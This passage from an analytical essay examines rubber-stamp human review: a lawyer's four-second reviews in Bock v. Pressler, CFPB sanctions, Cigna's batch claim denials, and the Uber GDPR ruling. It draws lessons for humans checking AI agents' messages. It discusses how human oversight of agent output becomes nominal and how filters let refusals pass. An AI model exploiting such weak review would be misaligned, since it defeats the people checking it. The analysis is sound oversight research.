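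The appeals court never decided that question. The Supreme Court had just ruled, in another case, that a person can sue in federal court over a broken statute only if they have suffered a concrete harm. In July 2016 the appeals court set aside Bock's judgment and told McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered one. McNulty (2017), in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that he had, and restored the judgment. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* (2017) describes the lack of a lawyer's involvement as the harm itself. The four-second ruling is still a trial judge's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

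Regulators did more about the firm than Bock could. In 2016 the CFPB found from the firm's own software that its lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on a case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. The firm had more than 300 employees but only 19 lawyers, according to Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer*. The firm and two partners had to pay $1 million, and a debt buyer that used the firm had to pay $1.5 million. They also had to start reviewing documents for each account before suing, and the firm had to keep an electronic record showing that it followed proper procedures.

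The firm had filed hundreds of thousands of lawsuits between 2009 and 2014, so its $1 million penalty came to $5 or less per lawsuit. Five more minutes of a lawyer's time on each case would probably have cost the firm more, so the duty to read the documents may have mattered more than the fine.

The CFPB alleged that one lawyer at a Georgia firm signed about 1,300 complaints a week, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Settles with Law Firm* (2015). In a 40-hour week, that would leave less than two minutes for each complaint.

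### Insurance claims denied in batches

The closest parallel to an agent's outbound message comes from the health insurer Cigna, where software made the decision, a doctor approved it, and the customer received a letter. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test for a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it not "medically necessary" in a letter that bore the signature of one of its doctors.

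A doctor at the insurer Cigna rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to internal records that the news organization ProPublica obtained with The Capitol Forum. Cigna's system, PxDx, compares each procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records.

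Over two months, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work among all the doctors. They may not have looked at each claim individually. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Cigna disputes this account. The company told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a later press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for relatively low-cost procedures. In a fuller statement, Cigna said it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, that PxDx denials are less than 1% of all its claims, and that the software only matches codes and uses no AI.

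These figures show that denials are a small share of the claims, but they don't answer the criticism. If Cigna pays 94% of the claims automatically, a doctor's judgment matters only for the other 6%, and Cigna's percentages don't show how long a doctor spends on those.

Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is what the test was meant to detect. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been justified, and Cigna paid. One reversal doesn't give an error rate, and appeals are a poor way to find one because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, nobody would look again at 285,000 of every 300,000 denials.

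Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let them amend and refile those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs could not claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

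By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. That month, in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for a timetable under which the plaintiffs would file their arguments for a class action by October 29, 2026, and Cigna would reply by January 11, 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. The figure of 1.2 seconds comes from journalists' reading of company documents.

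### Human involvement that is only symbolic

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered review in name only under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud after its software flagged them. The company said that trained employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

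In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge they had, and the drivers had not been able to give these employees their side of the story. The deactivations therefore counted as automated decisions, and the drivers had a right to learn how the software had reached them. The same day, in a ruling on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also treated fines and deductions from drivers' pay as automated decisions.

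In Bock's case, computer records proved that the review was too short. Uber lost because it could not prove that its review was good enough. A company that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers knew and could change, and a log that only lists their approvals is unlikely to be enough.

### Why the signers didn't read

Tiredness and habit, which researchers have studied in laboratory experiments, may explain some of this. But most of these signers could not have done the job properly even when alert, because of how their employers had arranged the work.

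Some employers measured how fast their reviewers worked. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard that showed how many PxDx cases they had handled. Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who reviewed requests for approval before treatment, a process separate from PxDx, said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that she had been catching mistakes in patients' files. In one file, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient. Correcting errors takes time, so a reviewer who finds many looks slow on a scorecard that counts only cases.

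Batch approval gave doctors no chance to notice something odd about a single claim. Noticing would also have been less useful without the records needed to judge the case. Gulko didn't have those records, and according to the former employees, neither did Cigna's doctors.

Signers also faced almost no consequences for approving a bad document. Pressler and Pressler won the vast majority of its lawsuits by default because the people it sued did not defend themselves, so even a wrongly approved complaint usually led to a win. Rejecting a complaint meant one fewer lawsuit for the firm.

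The companies accepted this because it saved them money. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which required a nurse and a doctor to review the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. So Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Most of those denials would not have been worth making if each had needed an ordinary review.

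Cheap approval therefore let bad letters through and also increased the number written. AI agents could have the same effect. No company would pay an employee to write individually to a million people about debts of $9.42, but an agent could do it for very little. If the company has to pay someone to read each letter properly, many may no longer be worth sending.

### The evidence that a review was nominal

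Time per item is the most memorable evidence, but what the signer could see mattered at least as much.

| Case | Time per item | What the signer had not read | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally's foreclosures | About a minute available | The paperwork | Unknown |
| *Clomon v. Jackson* | None | The letters and the debtor's file | None |
| *Bock v. Pressler and Pressler* | 4 seconds | The card agreement and the transfer of the debt | 1.5% |
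| Cigna's denials, according to ProPublica | 1.2 seconds on average | Patients' records | Unknown |

The share of cases Gulko rejected is the weakest of these signs, because software and staff had already removed many faulty cases before he saw them. Even a careful lawyer might have rejected few. McNulty mentioned the 10 rejections but based the ruling on Gulko's four-second review and the unread documents. He wrote that he might have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had learned in some other way what the documents contained.

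The example company's reviewer has about four minutes for each held draft. By the same tests, that time is useful only if the screen shows the order record and the return rule, because without them the reviewer is in the same position as Gulko.

### How far the cases apply to agents' messages

The rulings on debt collection concern a lawyer's signature, which implies to the recipient that a lawyer has considered the case. They don't make it illegal to send an email that nobody has read. They apply most directly to filings and letters that a professional must sign, such as a patent application. They are also a warning to any company that puts an employee's name on an agent's messages or tells customers that its staff review every reply. A customer's claim to an ordinary promised refund depends on what the company promised, and hardly at all on who read the message before it was sent.

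The incentives also differ. The debt collectors gained when people paid without arguing, and Cigna saved money when patients did not appeal. An agent that promises refunds too freely costs its company money, which gives the company a good reason to want reviewers to read its messages. That reason is much weaker when the agent's mistakes are refusals or demands for payment. The bicycle company should worry more about rubber-stamping in emails that turn customers down, even though a check for forbidden commitments would hold promises for review and let refusals through.

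Like incident reports, these cases became public because they were bad, so we can't tell from them how common rubber-stamping is or how many errors a proper review would have caught. McNulty did not have to decide whether Bock owed the money. To find out how many of the 663 complaints Gulko approved that day were wrong, someone would have had to check them against the account documents.
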